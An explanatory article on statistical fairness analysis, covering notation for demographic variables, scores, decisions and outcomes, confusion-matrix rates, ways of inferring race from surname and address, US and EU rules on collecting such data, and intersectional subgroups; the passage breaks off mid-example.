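# Demographic variables, subgroups, scores, ground truth and decisions in fairness analysis

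## The five quantities a fairness analysis records

Statistical fairness analysis studies whether a procedure that selects people, or predicts something about them, works differently for different groups. These procedures include college entrance exams, hiring tests, credit scores and the tools US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. An analyst can describe all of them with five quantities: a demographic variable, the subgroups it defines, a score, a decision, and a target variable that stands for the truth. Researchers studying educational and employment tests used these quantities from the 1960s. Machine-learning researchers, who build programs that learn to predict from past data, later arrived at the same ones.

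A hiring test shows how the five quantities fit together. Suppose a manufacturer gives every applicant for a machinist's job forty questions on arithmetic and mechanical reasoning. The demographic variable, A, is an attribute by which the analysis compares people, such as race, sex or age. A subgroup is the people who share one value of it, so A = a is one subgroup and A = b another. The score, R, is the number the test gives a person, here the count of right answers. The decision, D, is the yes-or-no action that follows, with D = 1 if the employer hires the applicant and D = 0 if not. The target variable, Y, is the outcome the employer hopes the score will predict, and serves as the ground truth in the analysis. Here Y = 1 if the person does the job satisfactorily after a year. The features, X, are the information used to compute the score, which here is the applicant's answers.

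An applicant, Ines, states her race and sex on the application form, and the personnel office files them separately from the test. Her X is the row of her forty test answers, each marked 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Adding them up gives her score, R = 29. The employer hires everyone who scores at least 25, the threshold t (testers call it a cut score), so for Ines D = 1. Nobody knows her Y until twelve months later, when her supervisor rates her work satisfactory and Y = 1 is recorded.

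Each step discards information. Another applicant may also have 29 right answers, but to different questions, and so have the same R as Ines with a different X. An applicant with 39 right answers gets the same D as Ines. With a score of 24, Ines would have had D = 0 and, in ordinary practice, no Y, because employers do not rate the work of people they turn away. This gap is usually called selective labels, as Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) note in their catalogue of fairness definitions, *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*.

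The same letters fit a lender's model as well as they fit the test.

| Symbol | Quantity | Hiring test | Loan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Demographic variable | Race, sex or age | Race, sex or age |
| A = a | Subgroup | Applicants who share one value of A | Borrowers who share one value of A |
| X | Features | Answers to the forty questions | Employment, credit history |
| R | Score | Number of right answers | Estimated chance of repayment |
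| D | Decision | Hire or reject | Grant or deny the loan |
| Y | Target variable | Satisfactory work after a year | Repayment or default |

Real records often lack one of the five. In July 1965 Duke Power, an electricity company, began to require a high school diploma and satisfactory scores on two commercial tests from new employees who wanted a job outside the lowest-paid department at its Dan River plant in North Carolina. The tests were the Wonderlic Personnel Test, which measures general intelligence, and the Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test. The thresholds were near the national median for high school graduates, so the tests would have screened out about half of all graduates. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court cited a finding by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the employment part of the Civil Rights Act,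 about another employer whose battery included the same two tests. There, 58 percent of white test-takers had passed the battery, against 6 percent of Black test-takers. The evidence therefore covered A, R and D, but Duke Power had no study relating the scores to Y. A vice-president testified that the company had adopted the requirements on its own judgment that they would improve its workforce.

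The Court ruled against the company on that point because Duke Power could not show that requirements that shut out Black workers were related to job performance. Guidelines the EEOC issued in 1970 already required such evidence from employers, which in the notation above means data on how R relates to Y. The agency is now moving to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, which succeeded those rules. The proposal has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, though the National Law Review reported that there was no final rule yet.

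### Where the letters come from

The notation comes from *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019), a history by two Google researchers that compares fairness definitions from the testing field with those from machine learning. (This is Margaret Mitchell; the first author of the catalogue is Shira Mitchell.) The paper takes A, X, Y and R from the *Classification* chapter of an online textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) had already used these letters, and t for the threshold, in its analysis of credit scores. Hutchinson and Mitchell use D where the textbook uses Ŷ ("Y-hat") for a guess at Y. D suits hiring better because the applicant receives an action rather than a guess.

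Testing researchers needed these quantities because of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VI of the Act bars discrimination by race, color or national origin in bodies that receive federal money, including universities. Title VII, which the EEOC reproduces as amended in *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (1964), bars employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It permits a professionally developed ability test if the employer does not design, intend or use it to discriminate. Congress added this clause after an Illinois examiner found that Motorola had discriminated against Leon Myart, a Black applicant who had taken a five-minute screening test. Several senators feared that the new law would likewise outlaw any test on which white applicants did better. Once the Act was in force, testers had to define a discriminatory test, and they proposed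 many definitions between 1966 and 1976.

Those answers were stated in different mathematical terms. T. Anne Cleary, of the Educational Testing Service, compared regression lines, the straight lines that best predict college grades from test scores. Robert Thorndike compared the number of people a test admits with the number who would succeed. It is hard to see whether the two definitions agree. In 1971 Richard Darlington rewrote both as statements about correlations, and this shared notation let him prove that they conflict except in special cases. A journal devoted its March 1976 issue to fair selection, and after that, according to Hutchinson and Mitchell, research on quantitative definitions nearly stopped.

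They date the machine-learning revival from 2011, though the textbook's notes list papers on the same problem from 2009. The new field grew quickly and repeated the confusion. Mitchell and colleagues complained in 2018 of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation", with the same condition appearing under several names. One notation can cover both fields because a test is, mathematically, a simple model. Its questions are the features, and a person's answers are the feature values. The scoring rule is usually a sum, sometimes weighted, so the model is linear.

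### Counting right and wrong decisions

To judge a test, an analyst needs the decision D and the ground truth Y for the same people. Suppose the manufacturer runs a trial in which it hires all 2,000 applicants in one round, whatever their scores. It records the decision the test would have produced for each applicant and, a year later, whether that person succeeded. Half of the applicants belong to group a and half to group b. The figures are invented and chosen to be easy to check by hand.

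Sorting people by D and Y together gives a four-cell table called a confusion matrix. In each cell's name, "positive" or "negative" refers to the decision, and "true" or "false" refers to whether the decision agrees with Y. A true positive (TP) is a selected person who would succeed, and a false positive (FP) is a selected person who would not. A false negative (FN) is a rejected person who would have succeeded, and a true negative (TN) is a rejected person who would not have.

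| | Group a, Y = 1 | Group a, Y = 0 | Group b, Y = 1 | Group b, Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 1 | 400 (TP) | 100 (FP) | 240 (TP) | 140 (FP) |
| D = 0 | 100 (FN) | 400 (TN) | 60 (FN) | 560 (TN) |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 300 | 700 |

Analysts choose by convention which outcome to code as 1, and that choice determines what each cell of the confusion matrix means. In hiring, a false negative is a capable applicant who is not hired. Analyses of pretrial detention usually write Y = 1 for a new arrest and D = 1 for detention, so the person harmed is instead the false positive, who is jailed but would not have been arrested again. The textbook calls this reversal a frequent source of confusion, so it helps to check the coding first when reading any fairness study.

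An analyst calculates five rates from the four cells, separately for each subgroup. Each rate is the share of people in a given set who have a certain property.

| Rate | Among | Share with | In counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | the whole subgroup | Y = 1 | (TP + FN) / everyone |
| Selection rate | the whole subgroup | D = 1 | (TP + FP) / everyone |
| True positive rate | people with Y = 1 | D = 1 | TP / (TP + FN) |
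| False positive rate | people with Y = 0 | D = 1 | FP / (FP + TN) |
| Positive predictive value | people with D = 1 | Y = 1 | TP / (TP + FP) |

The base rate is 500/1,000 = 0.5 in group a and 300/1,000 = 0.3 in group b. The true positive rate is 400/500 = 0.8 in group a and 240/300 = 0.8 in group b. The false positive rate is 100/500 = 0.2 in group a and 140/700 = 0.2 in group b. Group b has 40 more false positives than group a but the same false positive rate, because the rate is a share of the members who would not succeed, and group b has 200 more of them.

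The true positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse because both have the number of true positives as their numerator. Among people who would succeed, the true positive rate is the share the test selects. Among people the test selects, the positive predictive value is the share who succeed. An applicant who knows she can do the job cares about the first. A manager looking at a list of new hires cares about the second, and on the day of hiring knows only the decision D, since the outcome Y is still in the future. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar distinction, describing rates conditioned on Y as closer to the viewpoint of the people being judged and rates conditioned on D as closer to that of the decision-maker.

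Recording only the share of decisions that turn out right can be badly misleading, though it would be simpler. The textbook's example is a model that predicts that no one will have a fatal traffic accident in the coming year. It is right about nearly everyone but worthless as a measure of risk.

### Independence, with and without a condition

Dividing each of the eight counts by 2,000 gives the joint distribution of A, Y and D, which lists every combination of the three and the share of the population that has it. Group a's true positives make up 0.20 of all applicants, its false negatives 0.05, its false positives 0.05 and its true negatives 0.20. For group b the shares are 0.12, 0.03, 0.07 and 0.28. The eight shares add up to 1, and we can calculate every rate in the table above from them. The list is longer if the analysis keeps the score in place of the decision. A forty-question test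 has 41 possible scores, which makes 164 combinations with two groups and two outcomes.

This way of describing people assumes that they stay the same. The textbook compares a distribution to a fixed table from which rows can be drawn at random forever without changing it, but people change, sometimes because of the prediction itself. A school that predicts a student will drop out may step in and prevent it, and a manager who sees a new machinist's low score may train him harder or give up on him. The list also leaves out how the numbers came about. Two employers can have the same eight numbers, one because its managers dislike group b and the other because group b went to worse schools, and no calculation on those numbers can distinguish the two cases.

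The list is enough to determine whether its quantities are related. Two quantities are independent if learning one gives no information about the other. Month of birth and test score are presumably independent among adults, so the distribution of scores should be the same for people born in March as for people born in October. A ⊥ D means that group and decision are independent, that is, P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b). Here P is a share of the population or, equivalently, the probability for a person drawn at random, and the bar means "among people with". In the trial, Y is not independent of A, because the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3.

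Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. This matters because Darlington and other testing researchers worked largely with correlations. Suppose half of group a scores 10 and half scores 30, while everyone in group b scores 20. Both groups average 20, so the correlation between group and score is zero. Yet a threshold of 25 admits half of group a and nobody from group b. But correlations are much easier to calculate from data than independence is to establish.

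Two quantities are conditionally independent if they are independent within each group of people who share the same value of a third quantity. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and vocabulary are related, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Among children of the same age, the relation should mostly disappear. Shoe size and vocabulary are then independent given age, written shoe size ⊥ vocabulary | age. One can check such a statement by grouping people by the quantity after the bar and looking for a remaining relation within each group.

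For the hiring trial, D ⊥ A | Y means that among people who would succeed, the chance of selection is the same in both groups, and that the same is true among people who would not. Written out, the statement is a pair of equations:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

The upper equation compares the groups' true positive rates, which are both 0.8, and the lower one compares their false positive rates, which are both 0.2. Both equations hold, so in the trial the decision is independent of group given the outcome. The test still selects a different share of each group because their base rates differ. Each group's share is an average of 0.8 and 0.2, weighted by the proportions of its members who would and would not succeed.

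Y ⊥ A | D is a different condition from D ⊥ A | Y. It holds when the same share of each group would succeed among the people the test selects, and likewise among those it rejects. The textbook calls D ⊥ A | Y separation and Y ⊥ A | D sufficiency, and a procedure can satisfy either one without the other.

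## Demographic variables: which attributes are recorded, and how

Every applicant in the hiring trial already had a value of A. To assign such values, an analyst has to choose an attribute, decide which values it can take and find the right value for each person. Each of these steps can change the gap that the analysis reports. Age, for example, is a number that the analyst has to divide into groups, and the choice of cutoff changes who is in the older group. US employment law protects workers from the age of 40, while US credit rules treat applicants as elderly from 62. Race is harder to divide into groups, because an applicant who ticks both "Black" and "White" on a form could count in both subgroups, in a separate one for people with several answers, or in neither.

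### Protected, sensitive and demographic attributes

Most analysts take their attributes from a statute, such as Title VII, which lists five. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers US lending, has the same five and adds marital status, age (if the applicant is old enough to sign a contract), income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of rights under consumer credit law. Other US statutes forbid employers to discriminate because of disability, genetic information, or age (for workers 40 and over). Courts can also widen a list by interpretation, as the Supreme Court did in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) when it held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination.

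Several European Union equality directives forbid discrimination based on listed attributes, much as Title VII does. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also lists attributes, but prohibits organisations from processing data about them unless an exception applies.

| Attribute | Title VII | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | EU equality directives (employment) | GDPR, Article 9 |
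|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Religion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Age | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Marital status | No | Yes | No | No |
| Disability | No | No | Yes | As health data |
| Sexual orientation | Not by name | Not by name | Yes | Yes |
| Political opinions | No | No | No | Yes |
| Trade union membership | No | No | No | Yes |

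A protected attribute is one on which a law forbids or restricts different treatment. In European usage, a sensitive attribute is one whose data the law specially restricts. "Demographic variable" has no legal meaning and is the broadest of the three terms, since it can include attributes that are neither protected nor sensitive, such as a test-taker's first language. Machine-learning papers often use "protected" and "sensitive" as synonyms. This doesn't affect a proof, but it can mislead a European employer, who may record applicants' sex under the ordinary data protection rules but needs a special legal ground to record their ethnicity.

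### Recording an attribute and inferring it

Ines reported her own race and sex on the application form. Researchers usually check other methods of recording these attributes against self-reports, but some people skip the question, and answers depend on its wording. Past US censuses asked about Hispanic origin separately from race, and many Latinos answered the race question with "Some other race". Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) notes that the resulting imprecise data made anti-discrimination laws harder to enforce.

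Someone else can also judge a person's race or sex by looking. If a mortgage applicant declines to answer in a face-to-face interview, US rules tell the loan officer to fill in race, ethnicity and sex from appearance or surname. Cleary took some of her data on race from class pictures. What observers know about a person may affect what they write down. Saperstein and Penner (2012), in *Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States*, studied a survey whose interviewers recorded each respondent's race at repeated visits. The recorded race changed at least once for about a fifth of respondents, and interviewers became more likely to record people as Black after they had gone to prison or lost a job. Kramer, DeFina and Hannon (2016) replied in *Racial Rigidity in the United States* that ordinary recording mistakes could produce much of this pattern.

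Administrative records often keep whatever was first entered. On US death certificates, the funeral director records the person's race, ideally after asking the family. In a 2016 report, Elizabeth Arias and colleagues at the National Center for Health Statistics compared certificates with the race the same people had reported in earlier surveys, and estimated that 40 percent of American Indians and Alaska Natives were misclassified. Death rates for this group are therefore much too low when deaths are counted from certificates and population from self-reports.

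Most US lenders outside the mortgage market may not ask about race at all, so an analyst of car loans has no A to work with. The usual substitute is Bayesian improved surname geocoding, which Marc Elliott and colleagues described in 2009. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, later used it to look for discrimination by car lenders. The method combines two census tables. One gives the racial make-up of the people who share a surname, and the other gives the number of people of each race in every small area. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, joins them:

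P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / (the sum of the same product over all races)

Suppose a borrower has a surname whose bearers are 40 percent Black, 50 percent white and 10 percent Hispanic. He lives in an area that is home to 6 of every 100,000 Black Americans, 1 of every 100,000 white Americans and 1 of every 100,000 Hispanic Americans. (These figures are invented.) Multiplying each surname share by the matching figure per 100,000 gives 0.40 × 6 = 2.4, 0.50 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.10 × 1 = 0.1, which add up to 3.0. Dividing each product by 3.0 gives a probability of 0.17 that he is white, 0.03 that he is Hispanic and 0.80 that he is Black, which is double the 0.40 based on his surname alone.

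The second factor, P(area | race), is the share of Black Americans who live in the area. It is easy to confuse with the share of the area's residents who are Black, which the census table gives more directly. Using the latter share would count each group's national size twice, because the surname table already reflects it.

The formula assumes that surname and area are independent given race. This fails when a category contains smaller communities with their own names and neighborhoods. Among Asian Americans, for example, a Vietnamese surname makes an address in a Vietnamese neighborhood more likely. The method also distinguishes poorly between Black and white Americans, because they share many surnames. The estimate then depends mostly on the address, so a Black family in a mostly white suburb will often be classified as white.

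Hiring audits use names differently, because the researcher invents the applicants and so decides what A is. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 made-up résumés with randomly assigned names to employers in Boston and Chicago. The callback rate was 9.65 percent for résumés with distinctively white names and 6.45 percent for those with distinctively Black names. This design avoids errors in A, but a name can signal more than race. For *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, S. Michael Gaddis (2017) asked people to guess the race associated with different names. Respondents were less likely to recognise a name as Black if highly educated Black mothers commonly gave it to their children. An audit that uses only the most recognisable names may therefore measure a response to class as well as race.

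Researchers now run the same experiment on language models, which some employers use to screen résumés. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had five models score about 361,000 résumés with random names. The models gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones than their qualifications would explain, enough to shift the chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found a different pattern when they added realistic details to the prompt, such as a company description and an instruction to be selective. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percent, favoring Black over white candidates and female over male candidates. The models' answers also changed with cues such as the applicant's college,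 so removing names would not have made the résumés anonymous. Developers have since replaced the models both teams tested, and the teams' differing results suggest that such a finding applies to one combination of model, prompt and names.

### What errors in A do to a measured gap

In the trial, the test selects 500 of the 1,000 applicants in group a and 380 of the 1,000 in group b, a gap of 12 percentage points. Suppose the personnel office records the wrong group for one applicant in twenty, at random. The records still list 1,000 people in group a, but 50 of them belong to group b. The test selects 475 of the 950 people recorded correctly and 19 of the 50 recorded wrongly, so group a's recorded selection rate is 49.4 percent. Group b's is 38.6 percent, which reduces the measured gap to 10.8 points. With two groups of equal size and an error rate e in each, the measured gap is (1 − 2e)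 times the true gap. The true positive rate is 80 percent in both groups, so mixing them at random doesn't change it.

Errors that are correlated with the decision can distort the results more. Suppose a manager fills in the group from memory after the hiring round and records 50 of group b's successful recruits as members of group a. The records now show 550 selected out of 1,050 in group a and 330 out of 950 in group b. The gap in selection rates grows from 12 points to 17.6. The true positive rates become 450/550 = 82 percent and 190/250 = 76 percent, so an analyst would wrongly report that the test misses more of the capable people in group b.

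When A is inferred, each person has a probability of belonging to each group, and an analyst can use these probabilities in two ways. One is to apply a cutoff and count everyone above it as a member of the group, as if A were known. The other is to split each person between the groups in proportion to the probabilities. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus, Xiaojie Mao and colleagues, 2019) compares the two approaches. The difference can appear in the trial if the applicants come from two neighborhoods.

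| Neighborhood | In group a | Selected from a | In group b | Selected from b | All selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 800 | 420 | 200 | 100 | 520 |
| South | 200 | 80 | 800 | 280 | 360 |
| Both | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 380 | 880 |

An analyst who doesn't have A knows that North is 80 percent group a and South is 80 percent group b, and how many people the test selected in each, but not which group those people belong to. A cutoff assigns everyone in North to group a and everyone in South to group b. The estimated gap is then 52 − 36 = 16 points, while the true gap is 12. With weights, each person selected in North counts as 0.8 of a member of group a and 0.2 of a member of group b. Group a then has 0.8 × 520 + 0.2 × 360 = 488 people selected and group b has 392, a gap of 9.6 points.

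The cutoff puts members of group a who live in South into group b, and members of group b who live in North into group a. These members of group a do worse on the test than the rest of group a, and these members of group b do better than the rest of group b, so the cutoff exaggerates the difference between the groups. The weighted method is also wrong here, because it assumes the test selects both groups at the same rate within a neighborhood. In North the test selects 52.5 percent of group a and 50 percent of group b, and in South it selects 40 and 35 percent. Chen and colleagues proved that the size of the error in a group's weighted rate is the average covariance, within each value of the proxy, between belonging to the group and being selected, divided by the group's share of the population. In this example that is 0.006/0.5, so the weighted rate is 1.2 points too low for group a and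 1.2 points too high for group b.

Chen and colleagues then tried both methods on public records of mortgage applications, which include race. The cutoff method generally overestimated the disparity, by an amount that varied strongly with the cutoff chosen, and the weighted method tended to underestimate it. The true disparity may lie between the two estimates, as in the trial, but this depends on how selection works inside each neighborhood, which the analyst doesn't know.

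Nathan Kallus, Xiaojie Mao and Angela Zhou (2020), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, therefore calculated every gap that the data allow. Only 200 members of group b live in North, so between 320 and 520 of the 520 people selected there are from group a. In South the number is between 0 and 200. In total, the test selected between 320 and 720 members of group a, and the gap is somewhere between 24 points in favor of group b and 56 points in favor of group a. An analyst with only these data could not tell which group the test selects more often. The range depends heavily on the quality of the proxy. If each neighborhood were 98 percent one group, with the same numbers selected, the gap would be between 12 and 20 points in favor of group a.

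The range also narrows if the analyst assumes that the test never selects group b at a higher rate than group a within any neighborhood. The weighted estimate of 9.6 points then becomes the lower limit, which supports the claim that group b is worse off, but only for readers who accept the assumption.

### Deleting A from the features

An employer may leave A out of X, an approach computer scientists call fairness through unawareness. Hardt and colleagues dismissed it as ineffective because of redundant encodings, which are other features that make A predictable. These features can predict A together even if each is only a weak clue. Suppose a model uses yes-or-no features, each true of 60 percent of group a and 40 percent of group b, and unrelated to one another within each group. Guessing the group from one feature is right 60 percent of the time. A majority vote over 25 features is right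 85 percent of the time, and over 101 features, 98 percent. Accuracy rises more slowly with real features because they overlap, but a modern model may have thousands of them.

In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting program that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Amazon had trained the program on résumés from earlier years, most of them from men, and no input column recorded an applicant's sex.

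A decision rule that does not use the protected attribute A can make the same decisions as one that does. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, define a proxy as a feature that, in some context, makes it possible to infer the protected attribute when the context alone does not. In their example, from a set of German credit records, everyone recorded as single who borrowed for a car is a man. A rule that favors single people borrowing for a car therefore favors only men, though it does not use sex. They prove that whenever such a proxy exists, one can build two decision rules that agree on every real applicant, only one of which depends on the protected attribute. A test that just checks whether a rule uses A would classify only that one as discriminatory.

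The German example has a flaw in how A is recorded. Ulrike Grömping showed in 2019 that the code table usually distributed with these records is wrong. One code that researchers had read as "female" also covers single men, so nobody can recover every borrower's sex from the file. The absence of single women probably results from the coding. This coding problem does not affect the theorem, but it does affect the many fairness papers that use the dataset.

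Leaving out A can also harm the group it is meant to protect. Women are less likely to be arrested again than men with the same criminal record, so a risk score that ignores sex overestimates women's risk. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel (2018) make this point in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. Whether a court should use sex for this reason is a legal and moral question that the statistics don't settle. An institution that removes A from X still needs A in its files, because no one can calculate rates for each group without it.

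### What A stands for

So far, an error in A has meant a wrong entry for a person who has a true value, but some researchers doubt that race or sex has a true value to record. In 1966, when the field was just beginning, Robert Guion, an industrial psychologist who wrote about unfair discrimination in employment, pointed to "the scientific difficulty of establishing clear yardsticks" for sorting people by race. As Hutchinson and Mitchell observe, machine-learning researchers have met the same problem, and some have replaced racial categories with skin type on a dermatological scale or with groups that an algorithm finds in the data.

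Hanna et al. (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that race has several dimensions, and that a person's classification can depend on which one is used. These dimensions include the race people identify with, the race they report on forms, the race others see, the race they believe others see, their skin color and their ancestry. Hanna et al. criticise fairness research for treating race as a fixed attribute, when institutions such as censuses and courts created the categories and continue to change them. They want researchers to say which dimension their data record and to choose the one that fits the question.

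In the hiring trial, if the concern is that a manager reacts to an applicant's appearance at interview, the race the manager perceives is the relevant A, and a self-report that differs from it is the wrong measure. If the concern is that group b went to worse schools, where the applicant grew up and how institutions classified her family may matter more than what a stranger sees. A form and an observer may therefore disagree because they record different dimensions of race, with neither mistaken. Coarse categories are still useful. The pass rates of 58 and 6 percent that the Court cited in *Griggs* rested on two such categories, and no refinement of them would have explained away so large a difference.

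In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann object to the causal approach to fairness, which asks whether a decision would have been the same if a person's sex had been different and everything else relevant had stayed the same. Asking this requires treating sex as a separate cause that acts on other features, such as a person's occupation or career breaks. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these features are part of what makes sex a social category, so it makes no sense to imagine changing someone's sex while leaving those features unchanged. They conclude that a causal diagram cannot determine which differences are discriminatory, and that people have to argue about that on moral grounds.

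The dispute affects the definition of bias that Sonna and Grastien start from, in which a decision is biased if changing only the protected feature would change the outcome. Changing only the sex of a single man borrowing to buy a car gives a single woman borrowing to buy a car, and their data contain no such person. Sonna and Grastien therefore restrict the comparison to people who could exist, so they have to decide which attributes a woman could have.

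*Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, by D. James Greiner and Donald Rubin (2011), defends causal methods in cases like the résumé audit by proposing to study the effect of the race or sex that a decision-maker perceives. A researcher can change that perception by changing a name on a page, without having to imagine a different person. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, by Naftali Weinberger (2022), develops a similar defense. This approach works well for one decision by one employer, but it helps less with a difference that built up over decades of schooling and housing, because there is no single signal to manipulate.

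Part of the objection does not apply to the statistical fairness criteria. D ⊥ A | Y compares two groups of real people and does not require imagining a change of sex. It still depends on someone's decision about who belongs to each group, and on the judgment that it is fair to hold Y constant.

### Rules on collecting A

The race and ethnicity categories in most US data come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House agency. Its Statistical Policy Directive No. 15 is meant to keep data on race and ethnicity comparable across federal datasets (Congressional Research Service, *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15*, 2026). In March 2024, OMB revised the directive for the first time in more than 25 years. The new version combines race and ethnicity in a single question, and OMB (2024) encourages people to select every option that applies. "Hispanic or Latino" is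 now one option beside the others. "Middle Eastern or North African" is a new category for people whom agencies previously had to count as white. Some researchers worry that the combined question will hide Afro-Latinos in the statistics.

The revision remains in effect (OMB, 2025), but the government has done little to apply it. In September 2025 OMB postponed two deadlines. Agencies now have until September 28, 2029 to bring their forms into line, and in March 2026 OMB (2026) gave them a further year, until March 28, 2027, to submit their plans. By then an official named Calabria had publicly confirmed that the government was reviewing the changes (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). In May 2026 the Census Bureau stopped its plans to revise its largest survey, the American Community Survey, in 2027, and its rehearsal for the 2030 census used the 2020 questions. Other agencies have already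 switched to the revised standard.

For several years, federal files will hold two versions of A. A Lebanese American may be recorded as white in one and Middle Eastern in the other. An analyst who compares white and Black selection rates across the two versions could see the gap change even though no employer has changed anything.

In September 2026 the Census Bureau (2026) proposed rules under which the 2030 census would not ask about race or ethnicity, for the first time since the census began in 1790. The bureau called race one of several "immaterial personal characteristics" that should not distort the count, and asked for comments by October 13. Legal challenges are likely, Congress has the final say over the census, and a new administration could reverse the plan in 2029. If the plan takes effect, it will make redistricting and voting-rights cases harder. It will also make it harder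 to infer race from surname and address, because P(area | race) comes from census counts. Analysts would have to rely on increasingly outdated 2020 counts or on sample surveys, which are much less precise for small areas.

In the US, whether lenders may record demographic attributes depends on the type of loan. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders from asking about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex. For home mortgages, however, federal rules require lenders to collect race, ethnicity and sex and report them to the government, which let Chen and colleagues check their estimates against mortgage data. In 2010 Congress also told lenders to ask small businesses whether women or minorities own them. The CFPB issued rules for this in 2023, then postponed them, and in November 2025 proposed to narrow them. Because the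 ban still covers car loans and credit cards, regulators who want to measure a gap in those markets generally have to infer A.

EU law generally prohibits processing sensitive data, with exceptions. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, already allowed companies that develop "high-risk" systems, such as tools for hiring and credit scoring, to process sensitive data in order to find and correct bias. In July 2026 an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to developers of other AI systems and models, and to organisations that use AI systems. Recital 9 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that bias can arise from how an organisation uses a system, and in systems outside the high-risk class, such as scoring tools for public permits.

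According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company may use sensitive data only where this is "strictly necessary" and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must limit re-use, control and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. It must also record why it needed them. The National Law Review reported that EU data protection authorities asked lawmakers in January 2026 to keep the strict necessity test, and the final text does. A separate proposal, which the Council of European Dentists (2026) discusses in a paper on health data, would add exceptions to Article 9 of the GDPR.

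The AI Act also limits how companies may infer A. Article 5 bans systems that use biometric data, such as a face, to deduce an individual's race, religion, political opinions, trade union membership or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover sex or age. It also exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired image datasets, so a developer may still sort test photographs by apparent race to check whether a face recognition system works equally well for each group.

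Article 4a, which took effect with the amendment on July 27, 2026, mostly gives permission. It expressly creates no duty to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk class. Developers of high-risk systems will have such a duty, but the Omnibus postponed it, to December 2, 2027 for tools used in employment and credit, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, a company that sells a hiring tool in the EU may, under these conditions, collect applicants' ethnicity to check for bias, but the AI Act does not require it to check.

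## Subgroups: single attributes, combinations and small samples

The hiring trial compares two subgroups that differ in one attribute. Applicants also have a sex, an age and a nationality, and an analyst can merge several attributes into one by treating each combination as a value of A. Two races and two sexes give four values, such as "Black woman". The analyst can then calculate every rate in the earlier tables as before, for four subgroups instead of two. *Classification* uses this method to apply its criteria to any number of attributes.

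The number of combinations, or cells, grows quickly as attributes are added because it is the product of the number of values each attribute has. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) imagine a European audit with three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 subgroups before counting age. Most research considers far fewer subgroups. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) lists twenty fairness measures, most of them defined for a single attribute, often with only two values.

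The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term intersectionality in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989). The paper discusses *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), in which five Black women challenged layoffs by seniority. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, so Black women lost their jobs under a rule that dismissed the newest workers. The court considered sex and race separately and refused to let the plaintiffs combine the two claims. It found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women before 1964, although all of them were white. The paper also discusses a Black woman's suit against Hughes Helicopters, in which she could not use the company's figures for all women or for all Black workers and had to rely on the much smaller numbers for Black women.

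A table with a cell for Black women would have exposed the pattern at General Motors. But Crenshaw was also describing how disadvantage arises. A Black woman may face some treatment that white women also face, some that Black men also face, and some that neither group faces, and a single rate for her cell combines all three. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, describe intersectionality as an analysis of "interlocking systems of power and oppression". A variable with 2,592 values only lists cells with equal standing and does not represent these systems. The textbook acknowledges that its formal device does not address intersectionality.

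### What single-attribute rates hide

Suppose 250 Black men, 250 Black women, 250 white men and 250 white women apply for a job, and the employer selects every Black man and every white woman and nobody else.

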